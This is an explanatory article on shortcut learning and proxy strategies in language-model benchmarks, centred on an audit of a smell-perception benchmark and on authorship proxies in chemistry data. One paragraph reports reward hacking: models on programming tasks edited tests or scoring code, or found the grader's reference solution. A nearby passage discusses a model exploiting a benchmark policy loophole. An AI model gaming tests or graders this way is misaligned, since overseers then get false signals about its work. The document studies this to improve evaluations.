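# Shortcut learning and proxy strategies in language-model reasoning benchmarks, and how to detect them

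## What a proxy strategy is and why a benchmark score can hide one

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Researchers use the share that a language model answers correctly as a measure of some ability, such as reasoning about molecules. Shortcut learning occurs when a system finds the right answers through a feature that merely accompanies them. The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited him in Germany in the early twentieth century. Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof and appeared to read numbers and know the calendar. A commission examined him in 1904 and found no trickery. In *Clever Hans*, his 1907 account of the investigation, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans got the right answers from the questioner's posture.

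Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when no one could see the card. For addition, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so neither knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the result. Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans relied on sight. He answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not.

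Pfungst eventually spotted the signal. Questioners leaned forward a little after asking, and jerked their heads up slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans started at the lean and stopped at the jerk. As a final check, Pfungst gave the signals on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

Hans had already answered correctly when other people questioned him in von Osten's absence. That made fraud by the owner unlikely but did not remove the cue, because the new questioners also knew the answers and moved their heads. Varying a test exposes a cue only if the change breaks the link between the cue and the right answer.

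The sum was the *target property*, which the test was meant to measure. The head movement was a *proxy*, a different feature that correlates with the target property in the test items. Hans followed a *proxy strategy*, or shortcut, which means answering from the proxy instead of the target. A language model asked whether two mixtures smell alike could also use a proxy strategy by counting the molecules they share.

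The term "shortcut learning" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which brought together findings that several fields had described under different names. Animal psychologists speak of unintended cue learning, education researchers of surface learning, and machine-learning researchers of dataset bias. The paper defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. The failure may be slow to appear, because a proxy strategy looks exactly like success as long as the proxy and the target coincide.

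### Why accuracy cannot separate two strategies

Accuracy measures only how many answers are right, so two strategies that give the same answer to every item earn the same score. No analysis of those answers alone can show which strategy produced them. A larger test does not help if the new items come from the same source as the old ones.

In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (the stars were larger), or go by position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers put the shapes in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned to go by position.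 The usual way of testing a trained system would have missed this, because researchers split one collection at random into a training part and a test part, and any coincidence in the collection ends up in both.

A picture is an *agreement item* if position and shape indicate the same answer, and a *conflict item* if position indicates the wrong one. A test made up only of agreement items cannot distinguish the two rules, however many items it has, so comparing scores on agreement and conflict items helps an auditor distinguish them.

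Such coincidences often start with the people who write the items. In one dataset, models had to pick the correct line of argument, but the writers had unintentionally used the word "not" more often on one side. Geirhos and colleagues report that BERT, an early language model, could beat chance just by detecting that word. When researchers removed the cue, performance dropped to chance.

Proxy strategies can also come from how data is collected. A classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans did badly on scans from new hospitals because it had learned to recognise the hospital and use how common pneumonia was there. In some cases it recognised the hospital from a metal token visible on the scan. The essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* describes a skin-cancer classifier that treated rulers in photographs as a sign of cancer, because they were less common in photographs of harmless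 growths.

Proxy strategies can also work in chemistry. In *Clever Materials*, Jablonka (2026) trained models to guess, from a material's chemical description, who had published it. For one class of light-emitting molecules, the guess was right about 55% of the time, with 1,000 authors to choose from. Research groups specialise, so the group is a clue to the material's likely properties. When Jablonka gave a second model only the guessed author, journal and year, it predicted the colour of the emitted light better than a simple baseline, though worse than a model that had the chemistry. For battery capacity, the same procedure gave no improvement. These were small statistical models, not language models, but any system could use the same correlation because it is in the data.

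Training determines which of the available rules a system learns. The most common training objective for classifiers puts little pressure on a network to keep learning once it has found a simple feature that predicts the label, and the usual optimisation methods also favour simple functions. Geirhos and colleagues drew most of their evidence from networks trained on the same dataset that supplied the test. General-purpose language models are often tested on a benchmark without such training, and their proxies are then more likely to be regularities found in text generally. The rule "things with the same ingredients are alike" is a plausible example, and it is harder to trace to a single flaw in a dataset.

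### Other ways a score can mislead

Several other problems produce misleading scores, and an auditor who confuses them with proxy strategies will run the wrong test.

*Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares it to giving a student the exam questions in advance. A memorised answer helps with only one question, whereas a proxy also works on new ones. Testing a model on new items written in the old style will therefore expose memorisation but not a shortcut. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a model can also piece together an answer from similar questions in its training data. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of a 2025 conference keynote, calls this "approximate retrieval" and lists it alongside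 contamination and shortcuts, which it treats as separate items. Answers can also leak at test time. The maintainers of *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard for customer-service agents, withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because the file of worked examples supplied to it contained test items.

A fixed preference for one answer uses no information from the question. Hans had a habit of tapping 3, and Pfungst gave him little credit when 3 happened to be correct. A model that always chooses option A will score 25% on a four-option test whose correct answers are spread evenly. Shuffling the options reveals the habit. If the test's writers put the correct answer in one position more often than in the others, position becomes a proxy for correctness, and a model that always chooses that position will score above 25%.

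Ordinary mistakes also differ from proxy strategies. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the verb. A mistake can also be an inference that the evidence does not support. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models to state the rule behind puzzles in which one coloured grid changes into another. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. OpenAI o3's rule was to remove all the smallest objects, which was an ordinary mistake because it did not fit the worked examples. Google Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted every example,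 but it relied on colour codes that the designers had assigned arbitrarily, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. A wrong answer can therefore come from a proxy strategy, as Gemini's did on this conflict item.

Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting a flaw in how the task is set up or graded. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that, when given programming tasks, changed the tests or the scoring code, or found an existing solution that the grader used for checking. For an audit, it is better to treat reward hacking separately from shortcut learning because they need different remedies, although the two are related and Geirhos and colleagues count the first as a form of the second. If a model edits the scoring code, the grader needs better protection. That wouldn't help with a model that counts shared molecules, which answers from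 the item it was given without tampering with the grader, so the items have to change.

The hardest case to judge is a valid method that the designers did not foresee. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three language models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a procedure that resembles turning the hand of a clock. People do not add that way. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that a model should be judged by whether its method is general, not by whether people use it. On their view, an unfamiliar algorithm that works on new sums would count as competence at addition, but a giant table of memorised sums would not, because it would be useless for any sum outside the table.

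People sometimes disagree about whether a method is valid. In one airline benchmark the model plays a service agent, and the designers expected it to refuse changes to a basic economy ticket. Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the cabin, which the rules allowed, and then changed the flight, which they allowed for the better cabin. The benchmark marked this as a failure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution insightful and legitimate, but adds that similar behaviour in other contexts could count as reward hacking. The company's technical documentation, as quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5*, calls the same behaviour "loophole exploitation" and reports that it stopped once the policy stated its intent more explicitly. Whether such a method is valid depends on what the designers wanted to measure, which can't be determined from the model's answers alone, so the designers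 should write it down before the audit starts.

### Performance and competence

All these distinctions rest on the one between performance and competence, which Noam Chomsky introduced into linguistics in 1965. *Performance* is what a system does on a test, which for a benchmark means the score. *Competence* is the ability that people take the score to show. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids any claim about what a machine "knows". They illustrate the gap with two students, one who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails because of anxiety.

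Proxy strategies correspond to the first student's case, but an auditor also has to consider the second, because a model may fail a test of an ability it has. To test whether a model is sensitive to English grammar, an auditor could show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask for the number of the better sentence, or could compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Millière and Rathkopf cite work in which comparing probabilities often gave better results, which suggests that answering questions about grammar was an added difficulty. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about tests of whether a model can track someone's false belief, where a model may fail to produce the required format and still assign the higher probability to the correct ending.

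Geirhos and colleagues adapt a maxim from animal psychology and recommend against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would adequately explain the result. Millière and Rathkopf reply, in effect, that researchers already doubt language models' successes and almost always take their failures at face value. The maxim is the better guide to a high score that nobody has yet tested for shortcuts, but it is a poor guide to interpreting those tests, because when a model fails on an altered item, it may have lost its proxy or the item may simply be harder. Some benchmark designers avoid the issue by claiming less. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) refers to understanding in its title but presents its scores as evidence of performance, not of underlying competence.

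### Molecules as text, fingerprints and similarity

Language models usually receive molecules as text, most commonly in SMILES (Simplified Molecular-Input Line-Entry System). Letters stand for atoms, neighbouring letters are normally bonded to each other, and most hydrogen atoms are implied. Ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, is written CCO, for two carbons and an oxygen in a row. An equals sign marks a double bond, brackets enclose a side branch, and a repeated digit marks the two atoms that join to close a ring, so C1CCCCC1 is a ring of six carbons. The same molecule can have many correct spellings, so ethanol is also OCC. Similar strings can represent different molecules. COC has the same letters as CCO but represents dimethyl ether, which is a gas at room temperature, while ethanol is a liquid.

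Chemists often compare structures using a *molecular fingerprint*, a long list of ones and zeros in which each position records whether the molecule contains a certain kind of fragment, such as an atom and everything within two bonds of it. The usual measure of similarity is the Tanimoto coefficient, the number of fragments two molecules share divided by the number that occur in either. If one molecule has 40 fragments, the other has 50, and they share 30, the coefficient is 30 / (40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5. A value of 1 means the fingerprints are identical, but the molecules may still differ, since many fingerprints leave out details such as whether a molecule is left- or right-handed.

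Chemists rely on a rule of thumb that similar structures tend to have similar properties. It holds often enough to be useful in drug discovery, which also makes structural similarity an effective proxy. Using the rule to make predictions is legitimate, but it becomes a shortcut when a benchmark is presented as a test of something more, such as whether a model can work out how a particular change to a molecule alters its behaviour. Jablonka asks for the same distinction between useful prediction and chemical understanding.

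Structural similarity doesn't always predict how molecules behave. A small change to a drug molecule can remove nearly all of its effect, which chemists call an activity cliff. The two mirror-image forms of carvone contain the same atoms with the same bonds, but one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. By contrast, muscone and musk xylene both smell of musk but have little structure in common. Muscone is a large ring made mostly of carbon, while musk xylene is a small flat ring carrying nitrogen and oxygen groups. Pairs like these are natural conflict items for a test of smell prediction, because a model that relies on structural similarity will get them wrong.

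## A first audit: do models judge smell or count shared molecules?

The Olfactory Perception benchmark tests language models on questions about smell. In *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026) tested 21 model configurations on its 1,010 questions. Some configurations were the same model with different limits on reasoning. The eight tasks are to determine whether a molecule has a smell, pick its main descriptor from four, choose the more intense of two molecules, choose the more pleasant of two, select every descriptor that applies from a list of 138, compare two mixtures, name the human smell receptors that a molecule activates, and identify a food or other source from the molecules it gives off.

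The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 64.4% across the eight tasks. The top scores were 92% on judging whether a molecule smells and 80% on identifying sources, but no configuration scored above 35% on comparing mixtures. Longer reasoning raised the average by at most about two points.

Makri and colleagues attribute the poor results on mixtures to the models' use of a proxy, the number of molecules the two mixtures share. To check that explanation, an auditor should write down the target property, list the strategies that could have produced the answers, and work out what answers each strategy would produce before looking at the data.

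### What each strategy predicts

Each of the 100 items lists the molecules in two mixtures, with 2 to 10 molecules in each. The model chooses "Strongly Similar", "Slightly Similar", "Slightly Dissimilar" or "Strongly Dissimilar", and gives a distance between 0 (identical) and 1 (completely different). The target is how different the two mixtures smell to people, based on human data from three earlier studies led by Kobi Snitz (2013), Caroline Bushdid (2014) and Aharon Ravia (2020). Makri and colleagues put the results on a common scale and divided it into the four categories, with 25 pairs in each, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

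A model could arrive at its answers in several ways. It could judge smell by estimating what each mixture smells like and comparing the two. It could count shared molecules and call a pair dissimilar when there are few. It could answer "Slightly Dissimilar" every time. It could also judge smell fairly well but choose the wrong category, because the prompt doesn't define the boundaries between categories.

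| Strategy | Pairs that smell alike and share nothing | Pairs that smell alike and share nine molecules | Stated distances for pairs that share nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge smell | Right | Right | Follow the human results |
| Count shared molecules | Wrong | Right | All about the same |
| Always answer "Slightly Dissimilar" | Wrong | Wrong | All about the same |
| Judge smell, misplace the boundaries | Often wrong | Mostly right | Follow the human results |

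Pairs that smell alike but share no molecules are conflict items, because counting shared molecules gives the wrong answer on them. A model that relies on counting should fail these items, but failure doesn't establish that it counts, since a model that always gives the same answer or misplaces the boundaries would also fail. The stated distances are more informative, because a model that only counts has no basis for giving different distances to pairs that share no molecules.

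### How the models used the four categories

With 25 pairs per category and 21 configurations, there are 525 answers in each category. When the prompts used compound names, the correct answers added up as follows:

| Human category | Correct answers out of 525 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly Similar | 39 | 7% |
| Slightly Similar | 58 | 11% |
| Slightly Dissimilar | 315 | 60% |
| Strongly Dissimilar | 192 | 37% |

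The models clearly tended to call mixtures dissimilar. Their scores ranged from 18% to 35% and averaged 29%, not far above chance. The top score, from DeepSeek Reasoner, could be luck. A random guesser's score on 100 such items has a standard deviation of about four percentage points, so the chance that at least one of 21 guessers reaches 35% is roughly one in four.

The Claude models mostly gave one answer, choosing "Slightly Dissimilar" for 77 to 84 of the 100 pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 25, the same score a model would get by giving that answer every time. It got 22 of the 25 "Slightly Dissimilar" pairs right and three of the other 75. Other models spread their answers more widely. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 16 or 17 of the 25 "Strongly Dissimilar" pairs right and also got pairs right in other categories, which a model with one fixed answer could not do.

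According to a figure caption in the paper, every model scored 12% or below on both of the similar categories. But in the paper's counts by category, Grok 3 Mini, at its low reasoning setting, scored 9 of 25 (36%) on "Slightly Similar". The counts are probably correct, because they add up to the reported overall scores.

### The evidence for counting

For each pair, Makri and colleagues plotted the share of models that answered correctly against the number of molecules the two mixtures shared. Accuracy on similar pairs was about 85% when the mixtures shared nine molecules and close to zero when they shared none, one or two. Overlap was a poor predictor of the right answer, since 9 of the 25 "Strongly Similar" pairs had no molecule in common. In their reasoning traces, the text they write while working towards an answer, models listed which molecules the mixtures shared and which they did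 not.

The 85% is based on very few pairs. For one pair, it means about 18 correct answers from the 21 configurations. Three pairs at that level would need 54 correct answers, but the models gave only 39 across all 25 "Strongly Similar" pairs, so at most two pairs can have reached it. If two did, the other 23 pairs received three correct answers out of 483. The scores of individual models are consistent with this, since 15 of the 21 configurations got exactly two "Strongly Similar" pairs right.

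These one or two pairs are also agreement items. Mixtures of at most ten molecules that share nine are nearly the same, so a model that judged smell competently would call them similar too, and the result can't distinguish counting from judging smell. It is evidence against models giving a fixed answer, since nearly every model switched to "Strongly Similar" for these pairs and hardly ever used it elsewhere.

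The failures on pairs with little overlap are harder to dismiss because they involve many more items. Counting shared molecules could explain them, but so could a general reluctance to call anything similar. Models got between 30% and 80% right on dissimilar pairs with zero to two shared molecules, which both explanations predict. A pair that shares many molecules but smells different would better distinguish the two, since counting would lead to a wrong answer and reluctance to a right one.

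Overlap also varies with the source of the human data. *A semantic-based community model for high-fidelity tuning of olfactory mixture distances* (Satarifard, Sisson and colleagues, 2026) describes the aims of the three source studies. Bushdid's team increased the overlap between mixtures to find out when people could no longer tell them apart. Participants smelled three vials, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out. Ravia's team aimed to create pairs that smell alike without sharing any molecules, and asked people to rate how similar they were. The "Strongly Similar" pairs with high overlap therefore probably come mostly from Bushdid's study, and those with no overlap mostly from Ravia's.

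That matters because the two kinds of score may not mean the same thing. Tom, Ser and colleagues (2025) pooled the same three studies in *From Molecules to Mixtures* and noted that intermediate scores from the odd-one-out test and the ratings might not be comparable, but they did not correct for this. An auditor should therefore repeat any comparison of high and low overlap within a single source study.

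### Two pairs worked through

Makri and colleagues print three models' answers for one pair of four-molecule mixtures. Mixture A contains 4-propan-2-ylbenzaldehyde, 2-ethylpyrazine, 3,5,5-trimethylcyclohex-2-en-1-one and toluene. Mixture B contains 1-phenylethanone, benzaldehyde, bornyl acetate and methyl 2-aminobenzoate. The human distance between them is 0.37, which the benchmark classes as "Strongly Similar".

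None of the eight molecules appears in both mixtures, so a model that counts shared molecules would answer "Strongly Dissimilar" with a distance near 1. Comparing structural fragments would give a less extreme result, because 4-propan-2-ylbenzaldehyde is benzaldehyde with a three-carbon branch attached. The proxy therefore needs a precise definition, since "shared molecules" and "similar structures" lead to different answers here. A model that recalled the smell of each ingredient might also go wrong, because mixture A includes notes of cumin, roasted nuts and solvent, while B has bitter almond, pine and grape.

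Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "Strongly Dissimilar" with a distance of 0.85, and GPT-5 Pro gave the same category with a distance of 0.80. Both answers are consistent with either counting shared molecules or comparing the ingredients' smells. OpenAI's o3 answered "Slightly Similar" with a distance of 0.42. This was only 0.05 from the human value of 0.37, but o3 got no credit for accuracy because its category was wrong. If the scale from 0 to 1 were cut into equal quarters, both distances would count as "Slightly Similar". Misplaced category boundaries therefore explain o3's error, but not those of the other two models, whose distances were more than twice the human value.

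The paper also prints a reasoning trace for a larger pair, with six molecules in one mixture and nine in the other. The mixtures share two of their 13 distinct molecules, or 15%. People found them very similar, with a distance of 0.23. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "Slightly Dissimilar" in both formats, with distances of 0.58 and 0.62. In its trace, the model cites the 15% overlap but also describes smells, including orange blossom and green fruit in both mixtures, buttery sweetness in one, and musk and a sulphurous note in the other. A distance based only on overlap would have been about 0.85. If the trace is a fair record of what the model did, it seems to have compared the ingredients' smells here and treated overlap as one consideration among several.

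Makri and colleagues fault the model for analysing the molecules one at a time instead of predicting how they smell together, but that approach may be sounder than they suggest. Mainland (2026) reports in a workshop abstract, *Predicting Odor Mixture Character from Chemical Structure*, that a simple average of the components' odour qualities explained the smell of nearly all of the 432 mixtures a trained panel assessed. A model could therefore do well on the task by identifying each component's odour qualities accurately and averaging them properly. Claude's mistake in the printed example may have been to give the sulphurous ingredient too much weight.

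### What the stated distances add

The distances avoid the problem of category boundaries. Makri and colleagues compared them with the human values using Pearson correlation, which is 1 when plotting one set of numbers against the other gives a rising straight line and 0 when the two sets have no linear relationship. Setting every distance 0.2 too high does not lower a model's correlation.

The best models reached a correlation of about 0.35 on mixtures, compared with about 0.55 for the intensity of single molecules and 0.60 for their pleasantness. The mixture correlation should have been much higher if the models had ordered the mixtures well and only misplaced the boundaries. Noise in human judgements is too small to explain the low correlation, since Satarifard and colleagues found that repeated human measurements correlated at 0.69 and 0.74 in two new sets of mixture pairs. With only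 100 pairs, the uncertainty around 0.35 runs from roughly 0.17 to 0.51, so the models' ordering was probably better than random but still weak.

POMMIX, a specialised system that Tom and colleagues built to predict how alike two mixtures smell, scored much higher, with a correlation of 0.779 with the human data. It first learns to predict odour descriptors for single molecules, then combines the molecules in each mixture into one set of numbers and measures the distance between the two sets. A simple baseline that averages chemical measurements over each mixture reached 0.399, close to the best language models.

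The comparison favours POMMIX, the specialised system. Tom and colleagues trained it on human results from the same three studies that supplied its test pairs, while the language models received no such training. The team repeatedly set aside some of the 865 pairs for testing, so most of the molecules in a test pair had already appeared in training. POMMIX performed significantly worse on molecules that were absent from its training data.

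Overlap may also contribute to the specialised systems' scores. *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (Dong, Wang and Tewari, 2026) matched POMMIX on the same data with a much simpler method based on decision trees. The method improved because it was given the numerical differences between the two mixtures directly. Those differences shrink when the mixtures share most of their ingredients, so a system trained on them can benefit from overlap without being programmed to count shared molecules.

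Satarifard and colleagues ran a prediction contest in which the mixtures in each test pair shared no molecules, so counting shared molecules could not help. The combined predictions of six leading teams reached a correlation of 0.57 on 46 pairs. A version that used only predicted smell descriptors of single molecules, such as "fruity", did slightly better at 0.61, and it reached 0.54 on 50 further pairs. These figures are a fairer guide to what is possible without counting, although the test sets were small and the teams had trained on human mixture data. They also suggest that knowing how individual molecules smell helps a lot with this task, and language models have at least some of that knowledge.

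The stored answers from the Olfactory Perception benchmark would support a sharper analysis than the published one. An auditor could take only the pairs that share no molecules and correlate each model's distances with the human ones. A clear correlation would suggest that the model judges smell but misplaces the boundaries between categories, since a model that only counts shared molecules should show no correlation. To measure how much accuracy the model loses to misplaced boundaries, the auditor could sort its 100 distances, label the lowest 25 "Strongly Similar", the next 25 "Slightly Similar" and so on, and score it again. A regression on both molecule overlap and human distance would then estimate how closely the model's answers track each.

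### Other evidence on smell similarity

Single odorants have no shared ingredients to count. In *Odor Maps from the LLM-Derived Similarity Scores*, Harada, Aleixandre and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini the names of two odorants and asked it to rate how similar they smell from 0 to 1. Across 12,720 pairs, the correlation between its ratings and a human panel's descriptions of the same odorants was 0.332. Among three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, the larger ones agreed better with people.

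Language models evidently have some information about which substances smell alike. In this test it can't come from overlap, but it could come from another proxy. Harada and colleagues mapped the odorants once from the model's answers and once from the human data, and chemicals of the same class, such as alcohols, lay close together on both maps. A chemical's name often reveals its class, as the ending "-ol" does for many alcohols, so a model could partly reproduce the human map by matching names.

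Pashakhanloo and Murthy (2026), in *Learning Perceptual Geometry of Natural Odor Mixtures from LLM-Derived Descriptors*, measured how much overlap contributes in a much larger collection, the molecules reported in more than 1,200 foods and drinks. They asked a small Llama model to describe each item's smell from its name, then tried to use the lists of molecules to predict which descriptions would be similar. Plain overlap gave a correlation of 0.292. Learning how much to weight each shared molecule raised it to 0.368, and also learning which different molecules play similar roles raised it to 0.545. This last method still reached 0.432 on pairs with no shared molecules.

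Counting shared molecules would therefore produce some correlation on such data but miss most of the available signal. But the targets were a language model's descriptions rather than human ratings, so the numbers may reflect how people write about food more than how it smells. They still show why a correlation of 0.35 on the benchmark is hard to interpret. Overlap alone might produce a correlation that high, and Makri and colleagues do not report its score on their 100 pairs.

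None of these later studies repeated the benchmark's mixture task. The newest models Makri and colleagues tested were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro, so their results describe models available in early 2026. They conclude that the task is "fundamentally beyond current LLM capabilities." That is too strong for their evidence, even for those models, because they did not test whether clearer category boundaries or a different prompt would help.

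### Compound names and SMILES

The benchmark's second main finding is that all 21 configurations scored higher on average when the prompt gave compound names instead of SMILES. Makri and colleagues asked every question both ways. The gain from using names averaged about 7 percentage points, ranging from 2.4 for Claude Opus 4.5 (59.6% to 62.0%) to 18.9 for Llama 3.3 70B (33.8% to 52.7%). Makri and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely mainly on word associations and much less on reasoning about structure.

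The gap does show that names give the models something they fail to get from SMILES. Word association is a plausible explanation, because people who write about food and perfume use names and almost never SMILES. The gaps were largest for intensity, pleasantness and identifying a source, where recognising the substance helps a lot. The descriptor "spicy" was correct for nine molecules, but 11 of the 21 configurations never chose it for any of them. In the traces Makri and colleagues examined, models succeeded only when a name prompted an association, such as from 1,2-dihydroperillaldehyde to the related perillaldehyde and then to the spiciness of cumin.

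The size of the gap does not measure how much of a model's performance comes from association. A model that misreads a SMILES string will fail even if it could have reasoned correctly about the molecule. Names can also carry structural information. A chemist can work out exactly how the atoms are connected from the name "4-propan-2-ylbenzaldehyde", so a correct answer to a prompt that uses the name might come from structural reasoning.

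A small gap between scores on names and scores on SMILES strings is just as ambiguous, because a model may recognise the compound from its SMILES string and answer from what it has read. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to say whether the nerve agent tabun has a smell, both when given the name and when given the SMILES string, so it must have recognised the compound or the kind of danger it poses from the structure. For a precursor of chemical weapons, it answered correctly from the SMILES string but refused when given the name. GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each kept more than 95% of their score when they received SMILES strings instead of names. They may be good at reasoning about structure or at identifying compounds. To tell these apart, an auditor needs questions about molecules the model cannot identify.

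Some errors have little to do with the format. In the receptor task, Claude models assumed that a particular mutation had disabled one receptor, and they left that receptor out in all 24 questions where it belonged. GPT-5.2 Pro started from the same assumption in its traces but revised it, and included the receptor in 19 of the 24. The Claude models' error came from a mistaken belief about biology, not a proxy strategy.

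Switching between names and SMILES cannot expose the shared-molecule proxy either. A molecule that occurs in both mixtures is written the same way in both lists, whether the prompt uses names or SMILES strings, so a model can count the matches without knowing any chemistry. Makri and colleagues found similar correlations with the human mixture distances in the two formats. Counting would produce this result, but so would equally limited knowledge of smell in both formats.

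## Testing how much a proxy earns by itself

The easiest way to test for a proxy strategy is to measure the score the proxy achieves by itself, which the smell study did not do.

An auditor can run the test in two ways. A *proxy-only baseline* is a simple predictor that receives only the proxy, such as the number of molecules two mixtures share. A *partial-input test* runs a model on items with an essential part removed, such as multiple-choice options without the question. In both cases, the auditor calculates how much of the normal score remains.

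### Setting up the comparison

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the standard procedure for a partial-input test. The auditor chooses which part of the input to keep, removes the rest from every training and test item, trains a model from scratch on the shortened training items, and scores it on the shortened test items. For a proxy-only baseline, the auditor follows the same steps but reduces each item to its proxy value.

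For the smell benchmark, an auditor could calculate the share of molecules the two mixtures have in common for each of the 100 mixture pairs. The auditor could use 80 pairs to choose the cut-offs between the four categories, score the resulting rule on the other 20, and rotate until every pair had been tested once. The auditor would then report the rule's accuracy alongside chance and the language models' scores. Correlating overlap with the human distances takes even less work because it needs no training.

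When a proxy lies in the relation between two parts of an item, as it does here, the auditor has to calculate it and test it directly. A partial-input test would be the wrong choice because removing one of the two mixtures would leave no shared molecules to count, so the score of even a model that only counted them would probably drop towards chance.

The proxy-only and full models need the same test items, the same split between training and test data, and the same metric. Otherwise, a difference between their scores may only mean that one had an easier test. The comparison also needs a baseline, such as random guessing. If the correct answers are unevenly distributed, always giving the most common answer scores higher than random guessing and is a fairer baseline.

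*A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) reports a score of 28% on 3,842 exam questions for a baseline that ignores the question and picks whichever option was most often correct in training. It also includes a control that pairs each question with the options from a different question. A model that relies on the question should fall to chance on these mismatched items, while one that has learned what correct options look like would keep part of its score. Unlike deleting the question, this control keeps the item's format intact.

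With these figures, the auditor can calculate how much of the above-chance score the proxy retains:

share retained = (proxy-only score − chance) / (full score − chance)

Suppose a model scores 85% on a four-option test and a proxy-only baseline scores 40%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the share retained is (40 − 25) / (85 − 25), or 25%. Dividing 40 by 85 gives 47%, which credits the proxy with points expected from guessing.

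### Predicting a drug's activity from its authors

In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) tested whether knowing who made a molecule is enough to predict what it does. The idea came from a meeting where an experienced chemist glanced at some compounds and recognized one as a particular colleague's work. They used data from ChEMBL, a public database of measurements of how molecules act on proteins, taken mostly from published papers.

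They first trained a classifier to predict a molecule's authors from its fingerprint, choosing from 1,815 authors who each had more than 30 publications and more than 600 molecules in the data. They never split molecules with the same central ring framework between the training and test groups, which limited how much the classifier could gain by matching near-copies. Its top guess was one of the molecule's authors for 27% of test molecules, and its top five guesses included one for 60%. Guessing by how often each author appears would have succeeded 0.03% and 0.15% of the time, respectively.

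Some authors were especially easy to recognise. Carrie Haskell-Luevano's group makes large ring-shaped molecules that act on the melanocortin receptors, and few other entries in ChEMBL look like them. The classifier ranked her first for 75.5% of her test molecules. If a molecule looks like her work and the protein is a melanocortin receptor, "active" is a sensible guess, so authorship could predict activity.

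Blevins and Quigley then trained a second model to predict whether a molecule is active against a given protein. It received the identity of the protein and the 1,815 author probabilities from the first model, but not the fingerprint. They trained otherwise identical models on other inputs for comparison:

| Input to the model | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 0.500 | 0.249 |
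| Molecular weight and protein | 0.517 | 0.288 |
| Author probabilities and protein | 0.652 | 0.399 |
| Fingerprint and protein | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Author probabilities, fingerprint and protein | 0.658 | 0.415 |

AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random active molecule-protein pair above a random inactive one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average precision depends more on whether the pairs at the top of the ranking are active. Its chance level is the share of active pairs in the data, which is about a quarter here.

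The author probabilities retained 97% of the fingerprint model's above-chance AUROC and 83% of its above-chance average precision. Protein identity can't explain most of this performance, because the molecular-weight model would then have scored well too, and it barely beat chance. The 0.004 AUROC gap between authors and fingerprints is too small to rank the two, since scores varied by about 0.065 between random splits of the data.

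Neither model was very good, however. An AUROC of 0.656 is low, and a stronger structural model might far outperform one based on authorship. The experiment shows that authorship can match a simple structural model on these data, but not that it accounts for everything a model could learn from them.

A more serious weakness is that the author probabilities are not a pure proxy. The first model calculated them from the molecule's structure, so they can also carry chemical information. Blevins and Quigley checked for this by using simple linear models to predict individual positions of the fingerprint from the author probabilities, and the median AUROC was about 0.9. They conclude that chemistry and authorship are tightly entangled in public data. But the same result would appear if the second model were using ordinary chemical information compressed into the author probabilities.

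A stricter baseline would receive the real authors' names, which contain no structural detail beyond what the authors' habits imply. Removing information from an input is harder than it looks, so an auditor should always check what the supposed proxy still contains.

### How the metric changes the verdict

Jablonka used the same two-step design on five tasks in materials science, guessing the journal and year as well as the author. In each of ten rounds of training and testing, one model learned to predict the property from chemical descriptors, another from the guessed bibliographic details, and a baseline used neither. The study produced two figures that look dramatic, along with the intermediate result for light-emitting molecules and the null result for batteries.

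In both cases, the model had to predict whether a material was in the top 10%. For heat stability in metal–organic frameworks, which are porous crystals of metal atoms joined by carbon-based links, the bibliographic model had an accuracy of 0.901 and the chemical model 0.923. For the efficiency of solar cells made from perovskites, a family of light-absorbing crystals, the bibliographic model scored 0.900 and the chemical model 0.899.

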